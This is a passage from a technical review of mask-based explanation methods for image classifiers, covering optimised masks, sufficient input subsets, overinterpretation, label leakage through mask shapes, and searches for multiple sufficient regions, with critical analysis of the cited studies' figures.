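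Fong and colleagues then asked whether a larger visible area always gives a higher score. Among areas smaller than the one that reached the threshold, it did in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. They conclude that networks mostly add up evidence monotonically, but the test is weaker than it looks. If the threshold was reached at 5% or 10%, there were no two smaller areas to compare, so the test could not fail. The search also finds each mask separately, so the best 20% of the image need not contain the best 10%. The result does not show that VGG16 is a monotonic classifier, meaning one whose prediction stays the same when any part of the image is added to a region that supports it.

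### Training a network to produce masks

The searches described so far start afresh for every image. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, train a second network to do the work. It takes an image and a class, and produces a mask in a single pass. During training, it learns to minimise

λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·AV(M) − log f(M kept) + λ₃·f(M hidden)^λ₄

TV is the total-variation penalty and AV is the average mask value, which measures the visible area. The third term is small when the marked region alone gets a high score, and the fourth is small when the rest of the image gets a low one. The formula combines preservation and deletion in one mask. Dabkowski and Gal set λ₄ to 0.3 in their ImageNet experiments. A leftover probability of 0.01 raised to that power is still 0.25, so the training keeps removing weak traces of the object. Covert and colleagues show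 that this approach generalises several other methods that select a region.

Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate mask generator for each classifier, using 250,000 ImageNet photographs. At first the generators ignored the requested class and always marked the most prominent object. They fixed this by giving a wrong class 30% of the time and applying only the area penalty then, so that the best output was an empty mask. They also varied the fill at random, using a blurred copy half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. This kept the generators from adapting their masks to one fill.

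The trained generator produces masks for more than a hundred images per second without using the classifier. Each new mask is therefore an untested prediction, based on other images, of which region would keep the score. The investigator has to query the classifier to check it.

Dabkowski and Gal argue that masks optimised for one image are blurry and fit that image too closely, while a trained generator captures the classifier's general behaviour. Their generator's masks matched the objects better. On GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around these masks missed the labelled object in 36.9% of images, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's method. However, capturing general behaviour may be the wrong aim when explaining a single prediction. If the classifier relies on a spoon in one unusual photograph, a generator that has learned where objects usually are could miss the spoon. Dabkowski and Gal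 acknowledge that the generator may have its own biases.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation network directly on the deletion and insertion metrics. Both metrics depend on a ranking of the pixels, which changes in jumps, so the paper replaces the metrics with a smooth approximation. It reports denser and better aligned maps than those from existing methods designed for vision transformers. A good deletion or insertion score is less independent evidence for such a map than for one from RISE or LIME, because the network was trained to optimise those scores.

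### Optimised masks on vision-language models

Researchers now apply optimised masks to models that give written answers to questions about images. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) studied three open models: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian. They adapted IGOS++, a 2021 method that optimises masks for deletion and preservation together.

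A sentence has no single class score, so Xing and colleagues constructed one. They measured how much more probable each word or part of a word was with the real image than with a fully blurred one. If LLaVA-1.5 says that Leonardo da Vinci painted a picture, the later parts of the name are easy to guess from the earlier ones, even without the image. They kept only the parts of the answer that clearly depended on the image and used the sum of their log probabilities as the score. They also excluded questions that the models could answer almost equally well without the picture, which left between 34% and 47% of the questions in three test sets. Their results therefore apply only to answers that depend on the image.

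LLaVA-OneVision cuts the image into pieces at several resolutions, and the standard code for this step blocks the gradient. The researchers rewrote the code so that the mask could pass through the same cuts as the image.

IGOS++ combines two masks, and Xing and colleagues replaced them with one. This reduced the average time per sample from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds, but two masks had slightly better results on five of the six measures reported. With the finished method, they found that changing the vision part of a model significantly affected the highlighted regions. Changing the size of the language model had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.121), though there could still be one.

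### Why a search returns one mask among many

Xing and colleagues describe their optimisation as non-convex, which means it can have several separate low points. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts and can stop at a low point that is not the lowest. They reduce this risk, but do not remove it, by adding a penalty that makes the problem smoother at first and then fades away.

The mask that optimisation finds can depend on where the search starts. Suppose a photograph shows two robins, and let p and q be the visibility of the left and right birds, from 0 to 1. The score is the larger of 0.90p and 0.95q, and the total is the score minus a penalty of 0.30(p + q). The best mask shows only the right bird, for a total of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. But if the search starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the left bird sets the score, because 0.54 is more than 0.475. Showing more of the left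 bird raises the total, while showing more of the right bird only adds to the penalty. The search ends with only the left bird visible and a total of 0.60, and it stays there because showing a little of the right bird lowers the total. With the starting values swapped, the search finds the right bird.

The explanation therefore depends on the starting mask and the penalties. A search that starts from a circle in the centre of the picture may favour whichever bird is nearer the middle. A smoothness penalty is lower for one compact region than for several small ones with the same total area, so a mask in one piece does not show that the classifier relies on a single part of the image.

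A returned mask is still useful evidence, because one query is enough to confirm that this region, with this fill, gets the reported score. The search cannot confirm that nothing else would do as well. Fong and colleagues say that, once they have found the smallest area that reaches the threshold, no smaller mask can reach it. That would follow if they tried every mask size and each search found the best possible mask. In practice, each search is local, only smooth masks are allowed, and the sizes tried jump from 5% to 10% of the image. A region covering 7% could reach the threshold without being tried.

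Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, fix the size of the region and search for it without gradients. In their image-classification tests, they cut each image into 64 superpixels and draw random sets, each with the same number of superpixels. They keep the highest-scoring sets and make the superpixels in them more likely to be drawn in the next round. They return the best set they have seen, which they state is "not a certified global optimum".

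They also used these sets as starting points for a greedy search, which adds the most helpful superpixel at each step. For CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, starting from these sets raised the average insertion score from 0.8431 to 0.8679 on images the model had classified correctly. For ResNet-101, the gain was much smaller, from 0.8407 to 0.8478.

Gu and colleagues also provide direct evidence that an optimised mask can miss a region that exists. They took questions that two vision-language models had answered wrongly by reporting something that was not in the picture, and looked for a part of the image that would correct the answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, IGOS++ failed in 74 of 270 cases, even though they tried regions of many sizes from each IGOS++ map. Their own search failed in only 15, so in at least 59 cases IGOS++ missed a region that corrected the answer. For LLaVA-1.5, the failures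 were 89 and 12 out of 300, so there were at least 77 such cases.

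## How small a part of an image can preserve the prediction?

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) first choose a threshold score τ, then look for a small set of pixels that the classifier scores at τ or higher when all the other pixels are replaced with average values from the data. They call such a set a sufficient input subset. They prefer averages to zeros because zeros changed the predictions more.

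### Backward selection

The search has two stages. In the first, the program starts from the complete image. It hides each visible pixel in turn, along with any already hidden, and runs the classifier each time. It then keeps hidden the pixel whose removal leaves the highest score. It repeats this until every pixel is hidden, and records the order. In the second stage, it starts from the fully hidden image and restores the pixels in reverse order until the score reaches τ.

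The first stage runs to the end because the score can dip below the threshold and then recover as more pixels disappear. A program that stopped at the first dip could return more pixels than necessary.

A sufficient region is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Carter and colleagues prove only that removing any single pixel from their subset takes the score below τ. When the first stage reached this subset, it tried removing each pixel and chose the removal that left the highest score, which was already below τ. Removing two pixels could still bring the score back up to τ, because a classifier's score can rise when more of the image is removed.

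The subset may not be the smallest one in the image either. Suppose the robin photograph has three parts: the head, the breast and the rest. Hiding the head leaves a score of 0.80, hiding the breast leaves 0.75 and hiding the rest leaves 0.72, so the search removes the head first. The breast alone then scores 0.30 and the rest alone 0.35. Neither reaches τ = 0.5, so the program restores both and returns them as the subset, although the head alone would have scored 0.70. The search removed the head because hiding it lowered the score least while the other parts were visible. Carter and colleagues then repeat the search on the pixels outside the first subset, which in this example would find the head.

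They used the method to compare two networks of similar accuracy trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One was convolutional and the other was a multilayer perceptron, a simpler design without convolutions. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's subsets were mostly short connected strokes, while the perceptron's were spread over the whole digit. A subset sufficient for one network was usually insufficient for the other.

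### Hiding a hundred pixels at a time

Backward selection requires p(p + 1)/2 queries for an image of p pixels. That is about 525,000 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and about 4 billion for one of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3, a convolutional network from 2015. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS.

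The program uses the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, as Fong and Vedaldi's method does, instead of testing every pixel separately. At each step, it hides the 100 pixels whose loss should do the least harm, judging by the gradient, and then computes the gradient again. An Inception image takes 895 steps, and finding one subset for each of 32 images took a minute or two.

The second stage restores the pixels in the same blocks of 100 and queries the classifier as it goes. This tests directly that the final subset is sufficient, even if the gradients were rough. But the subset may be larger than necessary, partly because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, and hiding the pixel completely is a large change. The program also estimates the effect of hiding each of the 100 pixels as if the other 99 stayed visible. Finally, the last block restored may contain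 up to 99 pixels that weren't needed for the score.

### Predictions from a few per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues use "overinterpretation" to describe a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They looked for it first in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They trained three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet18, ResNet20 and VGG16) and ran the original backward selection on every test image. For images that ResNet18 classified with at least 99% confidence, 2.5% of the pixels (about 26) were enough on average to keep its confidence at 99%.

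They also kept a fixed share of each image's pixels, 5% or about 51, and set the rest to zero, which is the average after the usual normalisation. ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% on full images. On random 5% subsets, its accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. All three networks were slightly more confident, on average, on their own subsets than on full images.

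Backward selection looks for pixels that preserve the network's own prediction, so accuracy on the subsets it finds has to be close to accuracy on full images. This makes the comparison with random pixels uneven. The surprising result is how few pixels the search needed. Part of the reason may be that the networks were overconfident. When Carter and colleagues rescaled the scores to match accuracy more closely, ResNet18's average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. VGG16's grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 images still passed the 99% threshold, down from 9,048.

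Four volunteers tried to classify 100 of these masked images, all of which the networks had classified correctly and confidently. On average, they were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels (51) visible, 40.0% with 30% visible, and 68.2% with 50% visible. People score about 94% on the full photographs. This is good evidence that people cannot recognise most objects from 51 scattered pixels, but weaker evidence that the pixels are irrelevant to the object, because 51 pixels from the middle of a dog might be just as hard to recognise.

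Carter and colleagues ran the batched version on ImageNet images with a pre-trained Inception v3. On average, 9.1% of the pixels were enough for 90% confidence, but class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". Many of the subsets lay outside the object. For a pizza, the pixels followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. Over 1,000 images, the pixels were concentrated along the borders, so Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

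The location of a sufficient subset needs careful interpretation because it depends partly on the search. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20's sufficient subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image. Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from how the program chose between pixels with equal scores. When they made it choose at random, the subsets were still sufficient but moved towards the centre. On the same dataset, the batched method found sufficient subsets concentrated at the edges. The border pattern on ImageNet comes from the batched method alone.

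### Are the subsets real signals in the data?

Carter and colleagues' main test of whether the subsets only exploit the quirks of one trained network was to train new networks on them. They masked every training and test image down to its selected pixels, then trained the new networks on the masked training images and tested them on the masked test images. On CIFAR-10, a new ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy with 5% of the pixels. On ImageNet, with 10% of the pixels, the highest-scoring class from a new Inception v3 was correct for 71.4% of images (top-1 accuracy), compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that hold across the benchmark, even though people cannot see them. They also distinguish the subsets from adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, because the selected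 pixels keep their original values.

The retraining test also worked across architectures, but those results suggest another explanation.

| Network that chose the 5% | Its accuracy on that 5% | New network trained on the same pixels | New network's accuracy on them | Same architecture trained and tested on full images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
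| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

ResNet20 was more accurate with 51 pixels chosen by ResNet18 than with the whole photograph. A new network's accuracy follows the accuracy of the network that chose the pixels much more closely than it follows the new network's own ability. This is probably because the choice of pixels encodes the first network's prediction, which the new network learns to decode. The search for pixels had access to that prediction for every image, including the test images.

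The shape of the mask alone can carry this kind of information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task with two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". If an explanation method hides the object, a newly trained network can tell the class from the position of the hole. They split the information that a masked image x′ gives about the class C into three terms:

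I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

M is the mask, and I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is what the masked image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask adds for someone who has already seen the masked image. If every hidden pixel has the same recognisable value, the mask can be read from the masked image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In the left-right example with equally common classes, the mask provides one bit, which is enough to determine the class even if the visible pixels show only a blank wall.

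Rong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier only on the masks that heatmap methods produced. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

A network that learns to produce masks can also encode the class in its choice of which areas to leave visible. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) describes an experiment on images of the digits 0 to 4 with four solid rectangles added. The learned masks often kept some of the rectangles and hid the digit almost completely, yet the classifier was about 99% accurate because the choice of rectangles indicated the digit. Uncovering extra random areas reduced accuracy to about 33% for some digits. Doing the same during training made the masks concentrate on the digits, and accuracy then stayed above 93% on average.

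Random subsets avoid the problem because a random mask contains no information about the class. Carter and colleagues also trained networks on these subsets. ResNet18 reached 51.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a random 5% of the pixels, and Inception v3 reached 64.5% on ImageNet with a random 10%, about seven points less than the 71.4% it reached with the selected pixels. As Carter and colleagues argue, a small share of the pixels therefore contains a great deal of real information about the class. But most of the 71.4% doesn't depend on using the pixels that the original network picked out, so it is weak evidence of which pixels that network uses.

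### From "sufficient alone" to "used in the full image"

Even if the mask itself carried no information about the class, a sufficient region might not affect the original prediction. Suppose a network scores 0.90 whenever the robin's body is visible, 0.70 if only the head is visible, and close to zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the head alone is sufficient. In the full photograph, though, the score is 0.90 because the body is visible, and hiding the head doesn't change it. The keep-only test shows that the network could use the head when the rest of the photograph is hidden, but the network never received such an image in ordinary operation.

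Carter and colleagues' 2018 paper proves that hiding all the subsets found in an image takes the score below the threshold, and concludes that the values responsible for the decision must lie within them. The proof shows that the network needed something in those subsets, but other pixels may also have raised the score in the full image, even though they couldn't reach the threshold by themselves.

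Other methods lack even that guarantee. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) divides photographs into segments and looks for small groups of segments that are enough to preserve the prediction. For images that ResNet-101 labelled "Egyptian cat", these groups often contained an eye or an ear. But removing the groups had no clear effect on the prediction.

Reproducing the original score can take far more of the image than keeping the label. In the washbasin photograph described earlier, Kelly and Chockler needed 82% of the image to reproduce ResNet50's original score. Some of the pixels they added lowered the score from about 0.75 to 0.6, even though ResNet50 labelled those pixels "washbasin" when it was given them alone. A small region that keeps the label therefore leaves out pixels that raised or lowered the score.

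In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues gave ResNet18's 5% pixel subsets to other networks trained on full images. The original ResNet18 had classified 94.8% of these subsets correctly. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, classified 25.8% correctly, while VGG16 reached 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that support the same label, and that each network learns to rely on different ones.

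That is possible, but the search could produce the same result even if the networks differ little on ordinary photographs. Backward selection leaves the visible pixels unchanged, but it has great freedom in choosing the pattern of gaps, because there are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024. It looks for a combination that one particular network scores highly when the other pixels are blank. The transfer test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does make it unlikely that the subsets usually contain whatever both ResNet18 networks recognise in the full photograph.

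### How unusual images affect the result

A photograph with 95% of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the gaps themselves affect a network's predictions. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) hid 16 by 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and measured ResNet-50's accuracy. Hiding patches at random lowered accuracy faster than hiding the most important ones first. They attribute this to how the hidden patches are arranged. Scattered patches can look like a maze, as they did in Agarwal and Nguyen's test of LIME, while the important patches tend to form one connected area.

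Such effects can be strong. In the overinterpretation study, the pre-trained Inception v3 classified only 0.75% of images correctly from a random 10% of their pixels, but the same architecture reached 64.5% after training on images reduced in this way. The remaining pixels therefore contained information about the class that the original network could not use in that form.

This complicates comparisons between models. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, 2025) looked for small sufficient sets in 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each of 15 models, including recent large ones. Their program, ReX, divides an image into four parts, tests combinations of them, and subdivides the parts that keep the label. It repeats this 20 times with different random divisions, then ranks the pixels by how much they seem to matter and reveals them in that order until the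 original label returns. The average set took up about 5% of the image for the largest versions of ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional design, and EVA, a vision transformer with up to a billion parameters. It took up about 14% for the ResNets and 23% to 25% for the Inception models.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the large models have learned details too specific to their training data. They also suggest that models with large sets may cope less well with masked images. Both explanations fit the results. A model that tolerates blank areas well will make the same prediction with fewer pixels, regardless of what it uses in a complete photograph.

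The search method also affects the size of the part found. Kelly and colleagues needed an average of 24% of the image for Inception v3, although they required only that the original label rank first. Carter and colleagues needed an average of 9.1% for the same architecture under a stricter criterion, 90% confidence. Their average covers only images that the network was already confident about, which explains part of the gap. But their search could also pick scattered pixels by gradient, while ReX builds its ranking from blocks. Such averages are best read as upper limits, because a better search might find smaller parts.

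The two studies also report opposite results for misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones at every threshold they tried. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified images, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image area. The datasets, searches and criteria all differ, so each result may hold in its own setting, but the size of a sufficient set is not yet a reliable sign of an error.

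Kelly and colleagues found little overlap between the different models' sets of pixels. They compared the best model of each architecture on images that all of these models had classified correctly. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 if two sets share no pixels and 1 if they are identical. The average coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. They are low partly because the sets differ in size. If a set covering 5% of an image lay entirely inside one covering 22%, the coefficient would still be only 0.37. Kelly and colleagues do not claim that any of these sets is the only information a model uses.

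### Training the classifier on masked images

Including masked images in training can make them less strange to the classifier. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a mask generator together with a ResNet-18 classifier, which learns from both the masked and complete versions of every image. They fill the hidden areas with noise that has the same average and spread as the image. On ImageNet, the classifier reached 68.0% accuracy on masked images and 69.8% on complete ones, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The masks have an average value of about one half, so they are much less sparse than the subsets above.

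The region is small partly because of the training objective. In a test on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, Formby and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the masks sparse. The generator then left almost everything visible, and accuracy on masked images rose from about 67% to 75%. The classifier could evidently use pixels that the generator had hidden because of the penalty.

Formby and colleagues warn that their masks show what is sufficient for a prediction, not a complete account of how the model reaches it. They recommend comparing the masked and unmasked predictions, since a disagreement suggests that something outside the mask affected the unmasked prediction. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the classifier may still have used the area outside the mask when given the complete image.

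They also describe the masks as a direct guarantee of what information the classifier had. This is true of the pixel values, except where the mask is partly transparent. But the generator produces the mask from the complete image, so a hidden object can still influence the prediction through the shape of the visible area, as the digits did in the experiment with the rectangles.

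## Can several different regions each support the same prediction?

In the invented robin photograph, the head and the rest of the picture are each sufficient on their own at a threshold of 0.5. A heatmap cannot show this because it gives each patch a single number, which cannot express "either this part or that one". In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often real photographs contain such alternatives and designed a diagram to display them.

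### A beam search over 49 patches

The search uses the same 7 by 7 grid as the robin example. A region must reach at least 90% of the complete photograph's score, and no smaller part of the region may do so. The robin photograph scores 0.90, so a region would need at least 0.81. Neither the head, at 0.70, nor the rest of the picture, at 0.80, would qualify.

There are more than 8 billion ways to choose just ten of the 49 patches. Shitole and colleagues therefore use beam search, which develops a limited number of candidates, w, in parallel:

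1. An existing heatmap method ranks the patches, and the w highest-ranked patches become candidate regions of one patch each.
2. The program extends each candidate in 15 ways, each time adding one of the 15 highest-ranked patches that the candidate does not yet contain.
3. It queries the classifier on all the extended regions and keeps the w regions with the highest scores.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the candidates reach the threshold.

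With w = 15, each round takes up to 225 queries. Shitole and colleagues ran the search on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using VGGNet, a convolutional network from 2014, and setting hidden pixels to zero. About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer (ten patches cover about a fifth of the picture). For the other images, the smallest sufficient region the search found had between 11 and 49 patches.

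They also looked for sufficient regions by revealing patches in the order ranked by two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, and I-GOS is the predecessor of IGOS++, described earlier. With either map, ten patches were enough for only about 50% of the images. Testing combinations of patches evidently finds smaller regions than ranking the patches once.

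### One region per image, or two?

The paper contradicts itself on how many regions an image has. The text says that there are about two non-overlapping regions per image, and a table of averages gives 1.87 for w = 15. But a second table lists one region for 79% of the images, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%. These figures give an average of

1 × 0.79 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.01 = 1.19

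The percentages add up to 97%, but the missing 3% cannot explain the gap. Those images would need about 23 regions each, and the counts would vary far more than the first table reports. The first table also gives two as the most common number of regions, which is impossible if 79% of the images have one. The figures for regions that may share one patch conflict in the same way, since the text gives about five per image while the second table lists only one for 59% of the images.

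A later test by other researchers supports the lower count. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran Shitole and colleagues' program on 3,923 ImageNet images with VGG19, a version of VGGNet. The program found one region in 3,243 images, two in 489 and three or more in 191, an average of 1.25 per image. On VGGNet, at the 90% threshold, the search therefore finds two or more separate regions in about 17% or 18% of images. That figure fits the abstract of *One Explanation is Not Enough*, as published at NeurIPS in 2021, which claims only that "many images" have several such regions.

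### A graph of what each removal does

Shitole and colleagues designed a diagram called a structured attention graph. Its top row shows up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each region are the versions of it with one patch removed, then two, and so on, each with its score. A branch ends when the score falls below 40%.

The graph can show that patches jointly support a prediction. VGGNet labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart", apparently because a fence on the coast looks like one. The score was more than 83% with the fence and its reflection both visible and 52% with only the fence. The reflection alone was not enough for the label. A heatmap could mark both places as important but could not show that the reflection added to the evidence from the fence without being sufficient itself.

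Each score in the graph comes from an image with everything outside the listed patches hidden. A large drop therefore means that a patch matters within that small set. The same patch may matter much less in the complete photograph, as the robin's head does.

To test whether the graphs help people, Shitole and colleagues randomly assigned 60 engineering students to receive graphs, I-GOS heatmaps or Grad-CAM heatmaps. Each student saw ten photographs, each with two partly covered versions that did not appear in the graph, and predicted which version VGGNet would score higher for the original label. Students with graphs got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5 on average, so the heatmaps hardly helped.

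Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, unlike the other two groups, but they took longer to answer. Another 40 students tried reduced versions of the tool. Their answers were significantly worse when the graph lacked its lower rows, or when clicking on an answer no longer highlighted the relevant parts of the graph. Without the highlighting, students with graphs still did better than those with heatmaps.

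The study is good evidence that the graphs help people predict scores for partly covered images. However, the graphs list such scores, so the comparison favours them. Ten photographs are a small sample, and the questions did not test whether students understood how the network classifies a complete picture.

### MultEX: several regions from one ranking

Chockler and colleagues object that the graph method accepts a region if the original label scores high enough, even when another label scores higher. This matters little at the 90% threshold. In their ResNet50 test on ImageNet, the original label ranked first in 94% of the regions for which they list a rank. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, it ranked first in only 2%, and for one region it ranked 831st out of 1,000. They also point out that the method is not fully black-box, because it needs the network's gradients.

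The program MultEX always requires the original label to rank first, and a minimum score is optional. It begins with the ranking step of ReX, the program described earlier that tests random divisions of an image. ReX ranks pixels by *responsibility*, a measure from the theory of causation. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set of pixels that includes it, changes the label when hidden, and includes no pixels unnecessary for that change.

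The same definition works for larger parts of a picture. Suppose a photograph shows two robins, each sufficient by itself for the label. Hiding one bird leaves the label unchanged, but hiding both changes it, so k is 2 and each bird has a responsibility of 1/2. With three such birds, each would have 1/3. The sky has 0, because any set of hidden parts that changes the label would still change it without the sky. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the birds from the sky, whereas the sliding patch, which hides one place at a time, gave them all 0. Exact values would take far too long to compute for a real image, and ReX only approximates them.

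MultEX then extracts separate regions from the ranking:

1. It places a circle at a random position and hides everything outside it.
2. If the original label does not rank first, it enlarges the circle. If that fails too, it returns the circle to its first size and moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility.
3. When the label does rank first, it hides the whole image again and reveals the pixels inside the circle in order of responsibility until the label returns. This removes most of the pixels that are not needed.
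4. After many such searches, it selects the largest group of regions that overlap no more than the investigator allows.

The circles can be placed anywhere, so a region doesn't have to follow a grid. But circles are better suited to compact regions, and Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that regions in several pieces are harder to find. In a preliminary test on an image of a partly hidden bus, MultEX found a region in two pieces.

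On average, MultEX's regions covered about 8% of the image, compared with 14% for the graph method at the 90% threshold. MultEX's looser criterion may explain part of this difference, since keeping a label ranked first usually takes fewer pixels than keeping 90% of its score. MultEX took about 15 seconds per image and the graph method about 10.

A very large number of regions can each support the same prediction. Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image is green. In a completely green image, any half of the pixels is sufficient and no smaller part is, so every half is a different minimal region. A 7 by 7 grid, with "half" rounded down to 24 patches, would have about 63 trillion such regions. Chockler and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, knowing one region does not make it easier to find another.

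### The racket and the shorts

In an example from Chockler and colleagues, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". MultEX found three sufficient regions. Two contained part of the racket and scored about 0.23, and the third contained part of the player's shorts and scored 0.25. The researchers call this a concerning result for users of the model. A program that returned only one of the racket regions would have missed the shorts region.

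The example shows that ResNet50 can give the label "racket" to an image that contains no racket. Perhaps it learned to associate tennis clothes with rackets, as GoogLeNet may have learned to associate spoons with chocolate sauce. But the example does not show that the shorts contributed to the label in the complete photograph, where the racket was also visible. Chockler and colleagues do not report hiding the shorts alone or the racket alone. All three scores are low, although they were high enough to rank first among a thousand classes.

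### How common are the alternatives?

One argument for single explanations is that most images have only one compact region that supports the prediction. The search found only one for about four in five images on VGGNet, at the 90% threshold and on a 7 by 7 grid. Alternatives may be even rarer in medical images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) reports that multiple regions do not occur in its two datasets, one of brain scans and one of skin lesions. If a scan shows a single tumour, nothing else in it may support the label.

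Whether several regions each support the same prediction depends heavily on the classifier and the threshold. The table, calculated from Chockler and colleagues' counts, gives the share of about 3,900 ImageNet images for which each program found at least two non-overlapping regions. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer.

| Classifier | Graph method, 90% of the original score | MultEX, 90% of the original score and same label | MultEX, same label only |
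|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 28% | 13% | 98% |
| ViT-B/32 | 10% | 5% | 31% |

For ConvNeXt, almost all images have several regions that each produce the same label, but fairly few do when the score is also taken into account. Chockler and colleagues conclude that this network needs few pixels to produce a label but many to produce it with high confidence. Jiang (2024), in *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation*, describes a similar pattern as "compositional", meaning that the decision depends on many patches jointly, so removing some lowers the score but may not change the label. In "disjunctive" behaviour, by contrast, several small sets of patches can each produce a confident prediction.

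According to its abstract, MultEX finds more regions than existing tools. At the 90% threshold, this holds for ResNet50 but not for ConvNeXt or ViT-B/32, where the graph method found alternatives in about twice as many images. The requirement that the label rank first explains little of the gap on ConvNeXt, because the graph method's regions for that network almost always met it too. MultEX must therefore have missed some alternatives.

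Finding one region is weak evidence that there is only one. Beam search keeps the highest-scoring candidates in each round, so it can drop a second region whose score rises only after several patches are visible. When Shitole and colleagues widened the beam from 3 candidates to 15, the percentage of images with at least two regions rose from 13% to 18%. Forbidding overlap also lowers the count. Letting two regions overlap by one patch reduced the percentage of images with only one region from 79% to 59%. The fill matters too, since more images had a small sufficient region with a blurred fill than with zeros.

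Looser criteria let weak regions count as alternatives. In the last column of the table, a region counts even if the predicted class scores only 0.04, as long as every other class scores lower. The 92% for ResNet50 may therefore reflect how easily a label can rank first on a mostly blank image more than how many regions strongly support it.

The defence therefore holds for most images when the region must keep 90% of the score, but it has too many exceptions to be assumed for any particular image. On VGGNet and ResNet50, a second region was found for roughly a sixth to a half of images. Anyone who reports a single region should say how thoroughly they looked for another.

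### Regions that are both sufficient and necessary

Kelly and Chockler call a region *complete* if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both. Their program goes down the ReX ranking of pixels and keeps two images, one showing only the pixels it has reached and the other showing the rest. It stops when the classifier gives the original label to the first image but not to the second. The investigator can also require the first image to reach a chosen fraction of the original score.

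In the washbasin photograph described earlier, the complete region scored 0.757, and hiding that region changed ResNet50's answer to "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler call the further pixels that brought the score back to the original 0.6 "adjustment pixels".

Across three classifiers and three datasets, the sufficient regions found with ReX covered about 4% of the image on average, but matching the original score required about 53% of the image. That figure was 54% when the pixels were ranked with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. The size of the sufficient regions depended much more on the ranking method. With Grad-CAM, these regions averaged about 2,600 pixels on ResNet50 and about 30,500 on a Swin transformer.

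A complete region does not show whether its parts are alternatives. Suppose a photograph contains two robins. If either bird is enough for the label, a complete region has to include at least part of both, because hiding one leaves the other. If the classifier needs both birds, a complete region also includes parts of both. The two cases can give the same complete region, even though each bird is a separate sufficient region in the first case and no sufficient region leaves out a bird in the second. The investigator has to test each bird alone to tell the cases apart.

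### When revealing more changes the label

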